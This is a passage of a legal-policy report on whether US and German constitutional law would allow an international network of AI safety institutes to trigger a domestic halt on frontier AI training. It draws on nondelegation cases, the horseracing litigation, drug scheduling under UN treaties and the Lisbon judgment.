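If Congress did not act, the President could still respond to a finding by other lawful means, such as stopping training on the government's own computers. But the treaty alone would not let the President halt a private laboratory. Roberts reasoned that the Senate implicitly forbids the President to give a treaty domestic force when it approves the treaty on the understanding that the treaty has no such force of its own.

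### Should an international body face stricter rules?

Legal scholars disagree about how courts should answer the question that both cases avoided. Julian Ku has argued for a tougher nondelegation doctrine for international bodies and a "super-strong" version of the clear-statement rule. According to *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, he thinks that an international organisation needs democratic legitimacy to make its rules work but has none of its own, and that the United States cannot supply it by delegating power because the delegation is itself constitutionally suspect.

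Curtis Bradley took a milder position, proposing a presumption that an international body's decisions create no enforceable American law until Congress implements them. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, describes Bradley's later conclusion that the constitutional problems usually fade once one considers the surrounding legislation, court rulings and practice. For instance, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspections of private property, but Congress required a warrant from a US judicial official whenever the owner refuses consent. Ku, in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), agreed that refusing to treat delegations as self-executing would deal with most of them, though not all. Ku's tougher doctrine might stop a direct trigger that Congress had deliberately enacted, whereas Bradley's presumption would do little to stop one.

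McGinnis accepts that the United States can give an international body binding domestic power, but only through a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate. His main precedent is the Jay Treaty of 1794 with Britain, which set up commissions to make "conclusive" decisions on matters including debts Americans owed to loyalists. The Senate had not approved most of the commissioners. Alexander Hamilton defended the arrangement by arguing that the treaty power was very broad and that the two-thirds vote guarded against its misuse.

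An ordinary statute lacks that safeguard. McGinnis therefore argues that Congress cannot pass a law giving domestic force in advance to whatever a treaty body later decides. In his view, Congress may still enact a particular decision once the body has made it, because members of Congress then take responsibility for its content. A direct trigger would have to be in the treaty itself, so a halt law passed by simple majorities could not create one. McGinnis acknowledges that *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) is a precedent against him, because the Supreme Court held there that Congress may pass statutes to carry out a valid treaty. He considers that part of the ruling mistaken, but a company relying on his theory would need the justices to agree.

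Scholars who would allow delegation more freely have different reasons. According to McGinnis, Edward Swaine concedes that international delegations weaken democratic control but values them because they constrain the federal government and so spread power. McGinnis replies that international rules usually concentrate power by ending competition between jurisdictions. A worldwide training halt would be a clear example, since it is meant to stop laboratories from moving to a more permissive country.

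Kristina Daugirdas argued in 2007 that the nondelegation doctrine does not bar statutes that implement international delegations. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* reaches a similar conclusion. If the problem is that someone other than Congress is making law, it should not matter whether that person works in Washington or Geneva, and courts should ask only whether Congress supplied an intelligible principle. Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, goes further and would give a treaty body's decisions the rank of federal statutes whenever they are valid under the treaty and consistent with the Constitution. That would be a direct trigger without a halt law, which is difficult to reconcile with the clear statement requirement in *Medellín*.

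### Accountability, withdrawal and the cost of error

The two camps disagree partly about how much control Americans would lose. McGinnis objects that the President can neither appoint nor remove international officials, and that their work is less visible to Americans than a domestic agency's. The Harvard note answers that voters needn't understand an international organisation to punish the politicians who empowered it. Voters would surely notice a nationwide AI halt, so low visibility is a weak objection to a trigger, and the lack of control is a stronger one.

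The ability to withdraw might restore some US control. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* argues that international bodies have to consider American preferences if they want the United States to remain a member. It adds that the President could veto the methyl bromide exemptions because the parties decided by consensus, and that this may be more control than he has over some domestic regulators.

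McGinnis calls the power to leave a treaty "a blunderbuss rather than a scalpel". He imagines a President who could not supervise or dismiss the head of the EPA but could cancel the whole Clean Air Act. The agency head could largely ignore the President's wishes, because cancelling the Act would do the President too much harm. A President who disputed one finding under an AI treaty would be in much the same position. Leaving the treaty would free American companies from its restraints, but could also free their Chinese competitors. Congress could instead repeal the halt law, since a later statute overrides a treaty in American courts, but the United States would then be in breach of the treaty.

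A veto would be a much more precise tool, so the Harvard note's defence is strong for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two-member council but far weaker for the fifteen-member version.

The remaining disagreement is about the risks of allowing bad delegations and blocking good ones. McGinnis doubts that judges can tell which international delegations are worthwhile, so he wants the rules to make all of them harder to enact, in the hope that only the valuable ones survive. The Harvard note compares this to a tax on international agreements, which could weaken American negotiators and prevent harmless treaties. Allowing a bad delegation harms Americans, while blocking a good one may harm everyone exposed to the problem it was meant to solve, such as damage to the ozone layer.

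If the danger is real, this argument favours judicial leniency towards a halt. A mistaken halt delays products and wastes investment, but Congress can end it by repealing the law. If a court wrongly strikes down the trigger and a laboratory loses control of a model, a later statute may not be able to repair the harm. But a judge who relied on this difference would have to decide how dangerous AI is, and the Harvard note itself assigns such policy judgements to Congress and the President.

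### A delegation the Senate accepted

The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows how much power the Senate has been willing to give a treaty body. The treaty created a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle questions about compliance and decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon. The commission could also change the treaty's Protocol, which contained the rules for verification, without further Senate approval, as long as the changes did not alter the parties' basic rights and obligations.

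Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, objected to the commission's powers before the Senate voted. In *Crying Fowl?* (2010), he compared them to the New Deal poultry code that the Supreme Court struck down in *Schechter Poultry*. He argued that American diplomats would share the power to make law with Russian diplomats instead of with the Senate, and that the treaty gave them little guidance on how to use it. He doubted that the protection for basic rights and obligations meant much, since the commission would help decide what those were. He suggested that the Senate attach limits to its approval, such as forbidding American representatives to accept changes to the commission's own powers without a new Senate vote.

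The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, which shows that senators will accept a body that updates technical rules. That precedent would help an AI treaty that let experts revise how to count the computation in a training run. It offers much less support for letting a body's decisions directly trigger domestic legal obligations, because the commission could change nothing without American agreement and its decisions concerned two governments' weapons. No private company faced prosecution because of those decisions, so hardly anyone had grounds to ask a court whether the arrangement was constitutional.

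### The question left for a direct trigger

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may give domestic legal force to an international body's future decisions. A company challenging a law that does so could cite Randolph's warning, and the government could answer with Edwards's concurrence and the older cases on conditional laws, but none of these includes a holding on the exact question.

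The argument would then return to what the finding means. McGinnis writes that Congress could authorise the President to bail out companies if interest rates rose above a certain level, but could not make that power depend on the presidents of certain banks first declaring a bailout to be in the public interest. He argues that the law itself would then spread responsibility to people outside the President's control. His rule is stricter than the case law, as the tobacco growers' vote in *Currin* shows, but the feature he objects to is probably what a court would find most troubling. A count of failed safety trials is like an interest rate, whereas a declaration of unacceptable risk is closer to the bankers' opinion. Under a direct trigger, the halt would take effect without any American official having to agree with that declaration.

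## Does it matter that the deciding body lies outside the US government?

Congress can give power to a federal agency if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide the agency, but when it gives power to someone outside the government, courts also ask whether a federal agency stays in charge. This extra requirement, called the private nondelegation doctrine, grew out of cases about coal mining and, more recently, horse racing. The Supreme Court has not decided how the doctrine applies to a body made up of countries. But a company fighting a halt would almost certainly raise it against an international network of AI safety institutes, because Congress cannot put such a network under an American agency's control.

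### From coal mines to telephone bills

The main source of the private nondelegation doctrine is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A federal statute let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with the mine workers in their districts, and then imposed the results on smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) recounts. Congress had given the power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business, rather than to officials, who are presumed to be disinterested. The Court held that the law denied the smaller producers due process, the Fifth Amendment's protection against arbitrary loss of liberty or property.

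Congress amended the scheme so that regional boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this version because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision.

In *Currin*, decided between the two coal cases, tobacco growers voted on whether federal inspection would apply to their market. The justices distinguished *Carter Coal* because Congress had written the inspection rule itself. A direct trigger has the same structure, since Congress writes the halt and the network decides when it starts. So even if a judge treated the network as a private body, the government would have a respectable argument for the trigger.

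The argument is weaker if the network also writes part of the rule, for instance by lowering the compute limit. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit considered a law that let Amtrak, the passenger railway, both help draft performance standards for railways and block standards it disliked. The court held that Congress could not combine these powers, even if each would be lawful alone. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2015 because it regarded Amtrak as part of the government. The ruling is therefore not binding, but a company could still use its reasoning.

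In *Consumers' Research*, the justices applied the test from the coal cases to the private company that prepares the figures behind the charge on telephone bills. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The majority replied that the arrangement was lawful as long as nothing took effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given".

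In those last words, "freely" means readily: an agency may approve everything its adviser sends, provided that it could have refused. The Court did not hold that Congress may compel the agency to approve. If a halt law says that the Secretary of Commerce *may* issue the order, the Secretary could confirm every finding within the hour and the arrangement would very probably be lawful. If the law says that the Secretary *must* issue it, a company can argue that the Secretary signs the order but does not decide whether to issue it.

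### What the horseracing cases add

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private nonprofit corporation, the Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, oversees the Authority. Racing associations and several states have challenged the Act for years, and one of their early victories is directly relevant to the word "must".

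Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved, even if it disagreed with the policy. When commenters objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck down this arrangement because it in effect placed the Authority, a private body, above the FTC. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted that the amendment had fixed the defect. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits agree that the amended rulemaking power is valid, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

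A Secretary who had to order a halt after every valid finding would be in much the same position as the FTC before the amendment, which gave the agency power to change a rule after approving it. Congress could adopt a similar solution here by requiring the Secretary to order a halt at once but allowing the Secretary to modify or cancel it later. Treaty partners would dislike this, because the American halt would last only as long as an American official wanted it to.

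The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that these powers are unconstitutional because the Authority can use them without the FTC's approval. The FTC can reverse a penalty afterwards, but the court thought that was too late. A penalty applies immediately unless the FTC or an administrative law judge suspends it, and an accused trainer may settle before anyone reviews the case.

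The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the Authority's sanctions are open to review and that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before bringing any case. The challengers had also attacked the Act as a whole, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid.

According to figures from Texas that SCOTUSblog reported in 2024, the Authority had issued over 2,000 racetrack safety rulings and taken more than 375 doping actions, while administrative law judges had reviewed sanctions in only 13 cases. These figures support the Fifth Circuit's description of how the system works in practice. However, *Consumers' Research* suggests that an agency's control counts even if the agency rarely uses it. The Fifth Circuit's answer is more convincing, because the telephone company's figures had no effect until the FCC acted,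 whereas a trainer's suspension begins before any federal official has looked at it.

Both sets of challengers and the federal government, which wants the Fifth Circuit's decision reversed, asked the Supreme Court to hear the dispute. The petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published its account. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's August response to the Sixth Circuit petition, describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, a description that fits the rulemaking better than the fines.

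The Fifth Circuit's view of enforcement would pose little risk to a network that only published findings, since American officials would issue the orders and bring the prosecutions. But Scholefield and colleagues also want the institutes to examine models during development. If a halt law imposed a fine for refusing foreign evaluators access to a model, and no American agency had to approve their demand, that part of the law would probably be unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning.

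### Is an international body private, governmental or neither?

The Supreme Court's usual test for whether a corporation is part of the government comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), another Amtrak case. Congress must have created the corporation by statute to pursue governmental objectives, and the government must keep permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. In the 2015 case, the justices looked more broadly at who defined Amtrak's mission, directed its daily operations and supervised its budget.

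An international network of institutes would fail this test. States would create it by treaty, and the United States would choose the leaders of only one institute among many. Even on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States would appoint only half the members, not a majority.

The Congressional Research Service uses "private actor" for any person or entity outside the government, which would include the network of AI safety institutes. But the network isn't private in the ordinary sense. The justices in *Carter Coal* were worried about businesses regulating their competitors, and they contrasted those businesses with "an official or an official body". AI safety institutes are official bodies, though mostly of other countries, and they don't sell AI models.

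A company would answer that states compete too. If Chinese and French evaluators cast the deciding votes for a finding against an American model while laboratories in their own countries were a few months behind, the American company could say that its rivals' governments had shut it down, a complaint much like that of the small coal producers. The complaint would be weaker if the finding stopped all training above 10^26 FLOP in every member state, because the evaluators' own countries would bear the same burden. A general halt is therefore easier to defend on this point than an order about one company's model, although in other respects it looks more like legislation.

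*Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, a brief from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that no Supreme Court holding supports a stricter test for private recipients than for public ones. In its view, lawyers have either misread the cases that seem to say otherwise or overlooked the other doctrines on which those cases rested. If the justices agreed, the network's place outside the government would matter much less, and a defender of the trigger would mainly need to show an intelligible principle. But the Court applied the subordination test as recently as 2025, so it is probably too optimistic to draft a law on the assumption that they would agree.

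### Would the experts have to be federal officers?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause creates a separate difficulty. An officer of the United States is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under US law. The President must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, unless Congress lets the President alone, a court or a department head appoint the less senior ones. No foreign member of an expert network would have been appointed in any of these ways.

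John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, objected in 1998 to international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He argued that searching American facilities exercises federal power, and that the Constitution's Appointments Clause reserves such power for people appointed by the President and Senate or by other American officials. On this view, the clause exists so that voters can trace every use of federal power back to someone they elected.

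The usual reply is that the Appointments Clause covers only officers *of the United States*. An inspector employed by an international organisation holds no American office and gets his authority from an agreement between states. The Jay Treaty commissions are a precedent for this reply. The warrant requirement also keeps American officials involved whenever a chemical inspection is compulsory.

This reply works better for inspectors than for a direct trigger. As *Medellín* shows, a treaty body's decision usually has no domestic force of its own, so the experts' finding would bind a company only because of the halt law. The company could then argue that the experts were exercising authority under American law, whoever paid their salaries. It might add that a ratified treaty is itself the law of the land, so a seat on the network is a position established by law. The government would answer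 that this reasoning would make every treaty arbitrator a federal officer. The government probably has the better argument, but nobody has tested it on a body whose decisions expose Americans to prosecution.

The racing dispute could affect a company's chances of winning an Appointments Clause challenge to the experts. The Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's directors are not federal officers because the Authority fails the *Lebron* test. A racetrack, Gulf Coast Racing, has asked the Supreme Court to reconsider that holding, according to the docket tracker Supreme Court Report. The Cato Institute's Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, sides with the racetrack, arguing that anyone who directs a private body with government power needs a proper appointment. Under an argument published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the private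 label is likewise irrelevant, and the only question is whether the person exercises significant authority on a continuing basis. If the justices accepted this reasoning, a company would argue that a foreign label should not protect the experts either.

A confirmed trigger largely avoids the problem. The Secretary of Commerce is an officer appointed with the Senate's consent, and experts who only advise the Secretary don't exercise significant authority. The protection is weaker if the Secretary has no choice, for the same reason as before.

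### A drug law that already works much like a trigger

Section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 comes closer than any other American law to letting an international body switch on domestic legal obligations. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States. Normally the government must review the scientific evidence, hold formal proceedings and make findings about a drug before adding it to a schedule. Section 811(d)(1) waives those requirements when a treaty obliges the United States to control the drug.

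The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which the United States joined in 1967. A member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by giving notice that a substance may need control. The WHO reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states, then decides by simple majority vote. It can add a drug only if the WHO has recommended doing so. The decision binds each member state once the UN Secretary-General has notified that state. A state that disagrees has ninety days to ask for a review by the UN's Economic and Social Council, whose decision is final.

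If a treaty in force on 27 October 1970 requires the United States to control the drug, the Attorney General then "shall issue an order" controlling it, under whichever schedule he "deems most appropriate" to carry out the obligation. In practice the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues the order. The Attorney General can therefore choose the schedule, which affects the controls and penalties, but cannot leave the drug uncontrolled.

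In 2015, for example, the UN added a synthetic opioid called AH-7921 to the convention's schedules. The DEA then placed it in Schedule I, which made unauthorised possession, manufacture and distribution federal crimes. It did so without public notice and comment or the usual findings, explaining that the statute required it to act. Under this report's classification, section 811(d)(1) is a confirmed trigger of the *must* kind, although the DEA has some discretion over the terms of the order.

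Critics argued in 2023 that the section is unconstitutional because it lets UN bodies write American criminal law. They pointed out that American voters cannot hold those bodies to account and that the DEA cannot overrule them. They also cited Harry Anslinger, the first head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, who urged senators in 1967 to join the convention so that the government could use its treaty obligations to resist the legalisation of marijuana. The critics saw the treaty as a way to stop later voters from deciding a domestic question. Supporters of a conditional AI treaty want something similar, since their treaty is meant to bind a future government that would rather keep training.

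The best answer is that Congress and the Senate had already made the important choices. Congress wrote the penalties and limited the section to treaties that existed when it voted, so members could read the procedure they were adopting. The convention also gives the WHO a standard, because a new drug must have a potential for abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already under control, or be convertible into one of them. That standard is at least as precise as many principles the Supreme Court has accepted. An American official still decides whether the treaty requires control, picks the schedule and signs the order, and a court can review those actions. Because the section commands a specific official to act on a binding obligation, it also rules out the reading in *NRDC v. EPA*, where the D.C. Circuit treated the parties' decisions as political commitments.

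A court would probably uphold the section, but *Consumers' Research* does not settle the question. A judge who wanted to save the law would emphasise that the Attorney General has some control over the result because he chooses the schedule. A judge who followed the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning would object that he still cannot refuse to schedule the drug. The section's long use is also weaker evidence for its constitutionality than it seems, because judges had paid it little attention by 2023. Few people have a lawful business in a drug like AH-7921, so few had the money or the motive to challenge the order, whereas an AI halt would affect companies with ample money and strong motives to sue.

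A similar law, the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, restricted trade in diamonds that finance wars. It was to take effect only when the President certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had approved the restrictions. President George W. Bush thought that a duty to certify would raise the problem of delegating legislative power to international bodies, so when he signed the Act he announced that he would treat the certification as discretionary. A future President could do the same when signing a halt law.

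### An industry regulator or an international network?

American politicians and executives have recently become interested in a domestic alternative, an industry-run regulator for frontier AI. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those interested. Companies would have to join and pay for the body, which would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. It would enforce its own rules, and companies could appeal its decisions to a government agency and then to the courts.

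Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff examine firms, write rules and enforce federal securities law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. An AI body modeled on FINRA would, on this argument, have the same defect. The foundation made this case against FINRA in a 2026 court brief, so it is a litigant's position, not settled law. It also goes against the Fifth Circuit's ruling that the Appointments Clause did not apply to the racing directors because their employer was private.

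The industry body would also be more vulnerable to a challenge under *Carter Coal* than an international network would. If OpenAI and Google helped to choose the people who decide whether Anthropic may release a model, the conflict of interest would be commercial and direct. Evaluators from other governments might favour their own countries' firms, but they would at least have public duties and no financial stake in the outcome.

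The US government could supervise an industry body more easily than an international network. In explaining why the racing Authority was on weaker constitutional ground than FINRA, the Fifth Circuit noted that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. Congress could give an American agency all of these powers over an AI industry regulator. Other governments would be unlikely to join a network whose experts the US government could dismiss, and if they did, the network would lose the independence that makes its findings useful.

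An American agency could control the network's influence only when deciding whether to turn a finding into an order. If the network had "authority to pause development", the phrase in Scholefield and colleagues' abstract, the agency would have no such decision to make, and the network would be harder to defend than the industry regulator Morgan attacks. A network that reported to a Secretary who could refuse to act on its findings would be easier to defend than either, because it would have less power than FINRA already has.

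## What did the German Lisbon judgment forbid Parliament to authorise in advance?

The German parliament may not consent in advance to treaty changes that it cannot foresee. It may approve a clause that allows foreseeable changes, but it will usually have to vote again before the government lets one happen. Germany's Constitutional Court set out these rules in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union. The judgment is a closer match than American nondelegation cases for a halt that states approve now and an expert body activates later, because the German court considered whether parliament would still be in control years after its vote. American courts mainly consider how much guidance Congress gave when it passed a law.

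### How a voter can challenge a treaty

The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down any statute that conflicts with the Basic Law, including an act approving a treaty. The Lisbon case depended on three articles of the Basic Law.

Article 23 of the Basic Law lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to the EU, but only by statute and with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the German states. If the transfer changes the content of the Basic Law, two-thirds of the members of each chamber, the Bundesrat and the elected Bundestag, must agree.

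Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament cannot abolish these principles even by a unanimous vote, so it cannot give them up by treaty either.

Article 38(1) guarantees the right to vote in Bundestag elections. The judges read it broadly, because a vote would achieve little if the Bundestag had handed its important decisions to a body that Germans cannot vote out. Any voter may therefore complain to the court that a treaty takes too much power from the Bundestag. The challenger doesn't have to be a company that the treaty restricts.

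The people who challenged the Lisbon Treaty were mostly politicians. They included Bundestag member Peter Gauweiler, the Left Party's parliamentary group, and Klaus Buchner, the leader of a small party, according to a research note by the Bundestag's staff, *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009). They argued that the EU had a lasting democratic deficit and that Germany would lose its sovereignty under the treaty.

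In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, the court upheld the treaty and the German approval act. It struck down part of a second statute, on the role of the Bundestag and Bundesrat in EU decisions, because it gave them too little say over later changes to the treaty. Germany could not complete ratification until parliament had corrected the statute, which took the rest of the summer. All eight judges agreed on the result, and seven on the reasons.

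### No blanket authorisations

The judges held that Parliament may not give the EU "blanket authorisations", especially where EU decisions would bind people in Germany directly, as a direct trigger would. The powers that Germany transfers must be specific enough for the Bundestag to answer for them to voters. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it, and the judges held that Germany may never let it create new ones for itself.

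A constitutional problem arises when EU bodies can change the powers or voting rules that parliament approved, but parliament does not have to foresee every decision made under them. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that an act approving a treaty can only outline a programme, and that EU institutions will form a will of their own and interpret their powers generously. EU regulations, for example, bind German companies without a vote in the German parliament, sometimes after the German minister has voted against them in the Council.

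The judges called treaty clauses that allow such changes "dynamic". Germany may not accept a dynamic clause that amounts to a blanket authorisation. If the clause can be read as leaving control with the member states, Germany may accept it, provided parliament passes domestic safeguards. The treaty therefore survived although the German statute failed, and Germany could correct the problem in its own law without other governments having to renegotiate the treaty.

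The court called parliament's role a "responsibility for integration". The Bundestag had chosen the weaker statute itself when it could have claimed more power, but the court held that its responsibility did not allow that choice. This responsibility continues after parliament approves a treaty. Parliament may not give up its right to consent to later changes, or grant that consent "in the abstract in anticipation of future draft decisions".

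The judges also kept a way to intervene after ratification. In identity review, the court checks whether an EU act touches the core of the Basic Law that the eternity clause protects. If it does, the court declares the act inapplicable in Germany. Only the Constitutional Court may do this, so an ordinary judge with doubts has to refer the case. (In ultra vires review, its other check, the court asks whether the EU has exceeded its powers.)

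A successful identity review could put Germany in breach of the treaty. The judges accepted such a breach in exceptional cases, where it is the only way to protect fundamental constitutional principles. They noted that the EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2008, when it held that it could refuse to give effect to a UN Security Council resolution that infringed fundamental principles of EU law.

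### Decisions the Bundestag must keep

Some subjects are so important to self-government that the court allows only limited transfers of power over them. It named five: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxes and public spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools, family law and religion.

Under the judgment's strictest rule, the Bundestag must approve each deployment of German forces abroad, and no treaty can move that decision to the EU. Germany may not even agree to a treaty change that replaces unanimity with majority voting on EU military missions. The one exception is that the German government may make a preliminary decision to deploy if danger is imminent. This exception applies only to the government, which the Bundestag can remove, and does not extend to an outside body.

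The rule on public spending is looser. The EU may impose obligations that cost money and that the Bundestag must budget for, provided the Bundestag keeps overall responsibility and enough freedom to decide on revenue and expenditure. The Bundestag may not let an EU body substantially determine the type and level of taxes.

Criminal law lies between the two. The court regarded the decision to punish someone as a moral judgement that each political community should make for itself, through democratic debate. It allowed the EU to harmonise criminal law only for specific cross-border matters and under narrow conditions. One clause of the Lisbon Treaty lets the EU require criminal penalties in any field where it has already harmonised the law, if this is "essential" to carry out its policy. The court thought the clause potentially limitless and upheld it only on a narrow reading, under which the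 EU must show that its rules really are going unenforced and that only criminal penalties would solve the problem.

### Which later changes need another vote?

The Treaty of Lisbon contains several clauses that let EU bodies change the rules without the usual ratification in every country. The judges decided how far the German parliament had to be involved for each one. Parliament then wrote these requirements into the Responsibility for Integration Act of 2009. The Act covers the different kinds of clause in separate sections, as shown by the table of contents in lexmea's online copy, *IntVG Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*.

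| Treaty clause | What it allows | What Germany must do first | Section of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Heads of government rewrite treaty articles on internal EU policies | Pass a statute | 2 |
| Revision clauses for single subjects | EU governments introduce a common defence, extend citizens' rights, and so on | Pass a statute | 3 |
| General bridging clause | Heads of government replace unanimity with majority voting in most fields | Pass a statute | 4 |
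| Bridging clause for family law | Ministers make the same change for cross-border family law | Pass a statute | 4 |
| Other special bridging clauses | EU governments make the same change for a named subject, such as the environment | Approve the change by a parliamentary vote | 5 and 6 |
| Crime list | Ministers add new areas of serious crime in which the EU can set minimum rules | Pass a statute | 7 |
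| Flexibility clause | The EU acts without a specific power in order to reach a treaty objective | Pass a statute each time | 8 |
| Emergency brake | One government suspends a draft EU law on criminal justice or social security | Instruct the German minister | 9 |

Simplified revision was an easy case. The procedure can change 172 articles, including those on the internal market and monetary union, and the only limit on the content of a change is that it may not increase the EU's powers. The German legislature could hardly foresee how the heads of government might use it. The treaty already required each state to approve such changes under its own constitution, and the court held that in Germany this always requires a statute.

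The bridging clauses are closer to a trigger, because they fix the later change in advance and leave only its timing open. Under unanimity, any government can veto a proposal. A bridging clause lets the governments give up that veto, if they all agree, and decide by qualified majority, which under Lisbon means 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. Under the general bridging clause, the European Parliament must also consent, and any national parliament can stop the change by objecting within six months.

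The judges did not think these protections were enough, because a minister who agrees to majority voting may not realise how much influence Germany will lose in future cases. They also held that a right to object is no substitute for ratification, since it lets a change go ahead when parliament does nothing. Germany's representative may therefore agree to use the general bridging clause only after parliament has passed a statute.

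Most of the special bridging clauses apply to subjects that the treaty defines, such as environmental policy, parts of labour law and the EU's long-term budget, so the Bundestag could see in 2009 which vetoes Germany might lose. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), explains that these clauses need no new statute because the treaty already determines their subjects sufficiently. But the Bundestag must still approve the switch within a time limit, as must the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it, and silence does not count as approval.

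This part of the judgment is the most useful for anyone designing a conditional treaty. The court required a vote even though the Bundestag already knew the subject and the exact legal change, and governments had only to decide when to make it. The court also ruled out a common diplomatic shortcut, in which a change takes effect unless parliament objects before a deadline.

The flexibility clause worried the judges most. It lets the EU act without a specific power if action is necessary to achieve one of the treaty's objectives. The earlier version applied only to the common market, but Lisbon extended it to almost every EU policy except foreign and security policy. Ministers must agree unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. The court still thought the clause came close to letting the EU extend its own powers, because nobody could predict how the EU would use it. It therefore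 required a German statute for every use.

The crime list also resembles a trigger, because additions to it depend on events. The treaty lists serious crimes for which the EU may set minimum definitions and penalties, and lets ministers add others "on the basis of developments in crime". The judges treated an addition as a new transfer of power, so Germany needs a statute before its minister can agree to one.

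American law is more permissive about a similar list, since Congress does not vote again when the UN drugs commission adds a substance. But the commission adds one drug at a time, whereas EU ministers would open a new area of criminal law to EU rules. The German court objected to new categories of power, so its reasoning does not necessarily extend to new items in a category that parliament has already approved.

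Other changes need no further vote. Under the treaties in force before Lisbon, for example, ministers could unanimously change the number of European Commissioners, and the court did not object to clauses of that kind. It also did not object to a clause stating that the EU "shall provide itself with the means" to attain its objectives, because it read those words as a political declaration that created no new power.

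The Responsibility for Integration Act largely adopted this scheme. According to *Against the executive tide* (2010), a study of the German parliament's role in EU affairs, the new legislation mostly followed the judgment and protected parliament from being sidelined.

### Why should parliament have to approve a change twice?

The judgment drew heavy criticism from constitutional lawyers. Halberstam and Möllers, in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"* (2009), saw no reason for the bridging clauses to need another vote. They argued that everyone knew what majority voting was and that the treaty named the areas where it might apply. The member states could have introduced majority voting in all those areas at once, with the Bundestag approving it in a single statute. In their view, if parliament may give up a veto today, it should also be able to let the government give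 it up later.

Supporters of a conditional AI treaty could make the same argument. If the Bundestag can ban large training runs immediately, it seems odd to say it cannot agree now to ban them later, when the danger is greater.

The court held that members of the Bundestag could see roughly how much influence Germany would lose, but could not judge in advance whether the EU would be democratic enough, at the time of the switch, to justify majority decisions. This isn't fully convincing, because parliament may approve an immediate switch despite the same uncertainty about the future. Accountability is a better reason. Members who give up a veto today have to defend the decision at the next election, but if governments give it up ten years later, ministers can point to the old approval act.

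Halberstam and Möllers also attacked the list of subjects that the Bundestag must keep. The judges said these subjects had always been central to democratic self-government, but gave no theory to support the claim. Yet religion was a subject of the 1648 treaties that founded the modern system of sovereign states. The list also omits control of the currency, a classic power of the state, and civil law, although a common civil code was central to the new German nation-state. Halberstam and Möllers noticed that the protected subjects matched those of the special bridging clauses, and suspected that the court had chosen its result first and then devised a theory to justify it.

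If this criticism is right and the list rests on no principle, lawyers cannot easily predict whether the judges would add a new subject to it, such as control over a technology that affects the whole economy.

Halberstam and Möllers also object that Article 23(3) of the Basic Law already deals with the relationship between parliament and government in EU affairs. On their reading, it allows the Bundestag to commit the government to a position but does not force it to do so. The judges hardly discussed this provision and relied on the general reference to democratic principles in Article 23(1), which they read together with the eternity clause. Halberstam and Möllers argue that the drafters of the eternity clause wanted to prevent another slide into dictatorship like that of 1933, and did not have European cooperation in mind. They add that in several cases about NATO the court had, by contrast,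 declined to require parliament's participation as the alliance developed.

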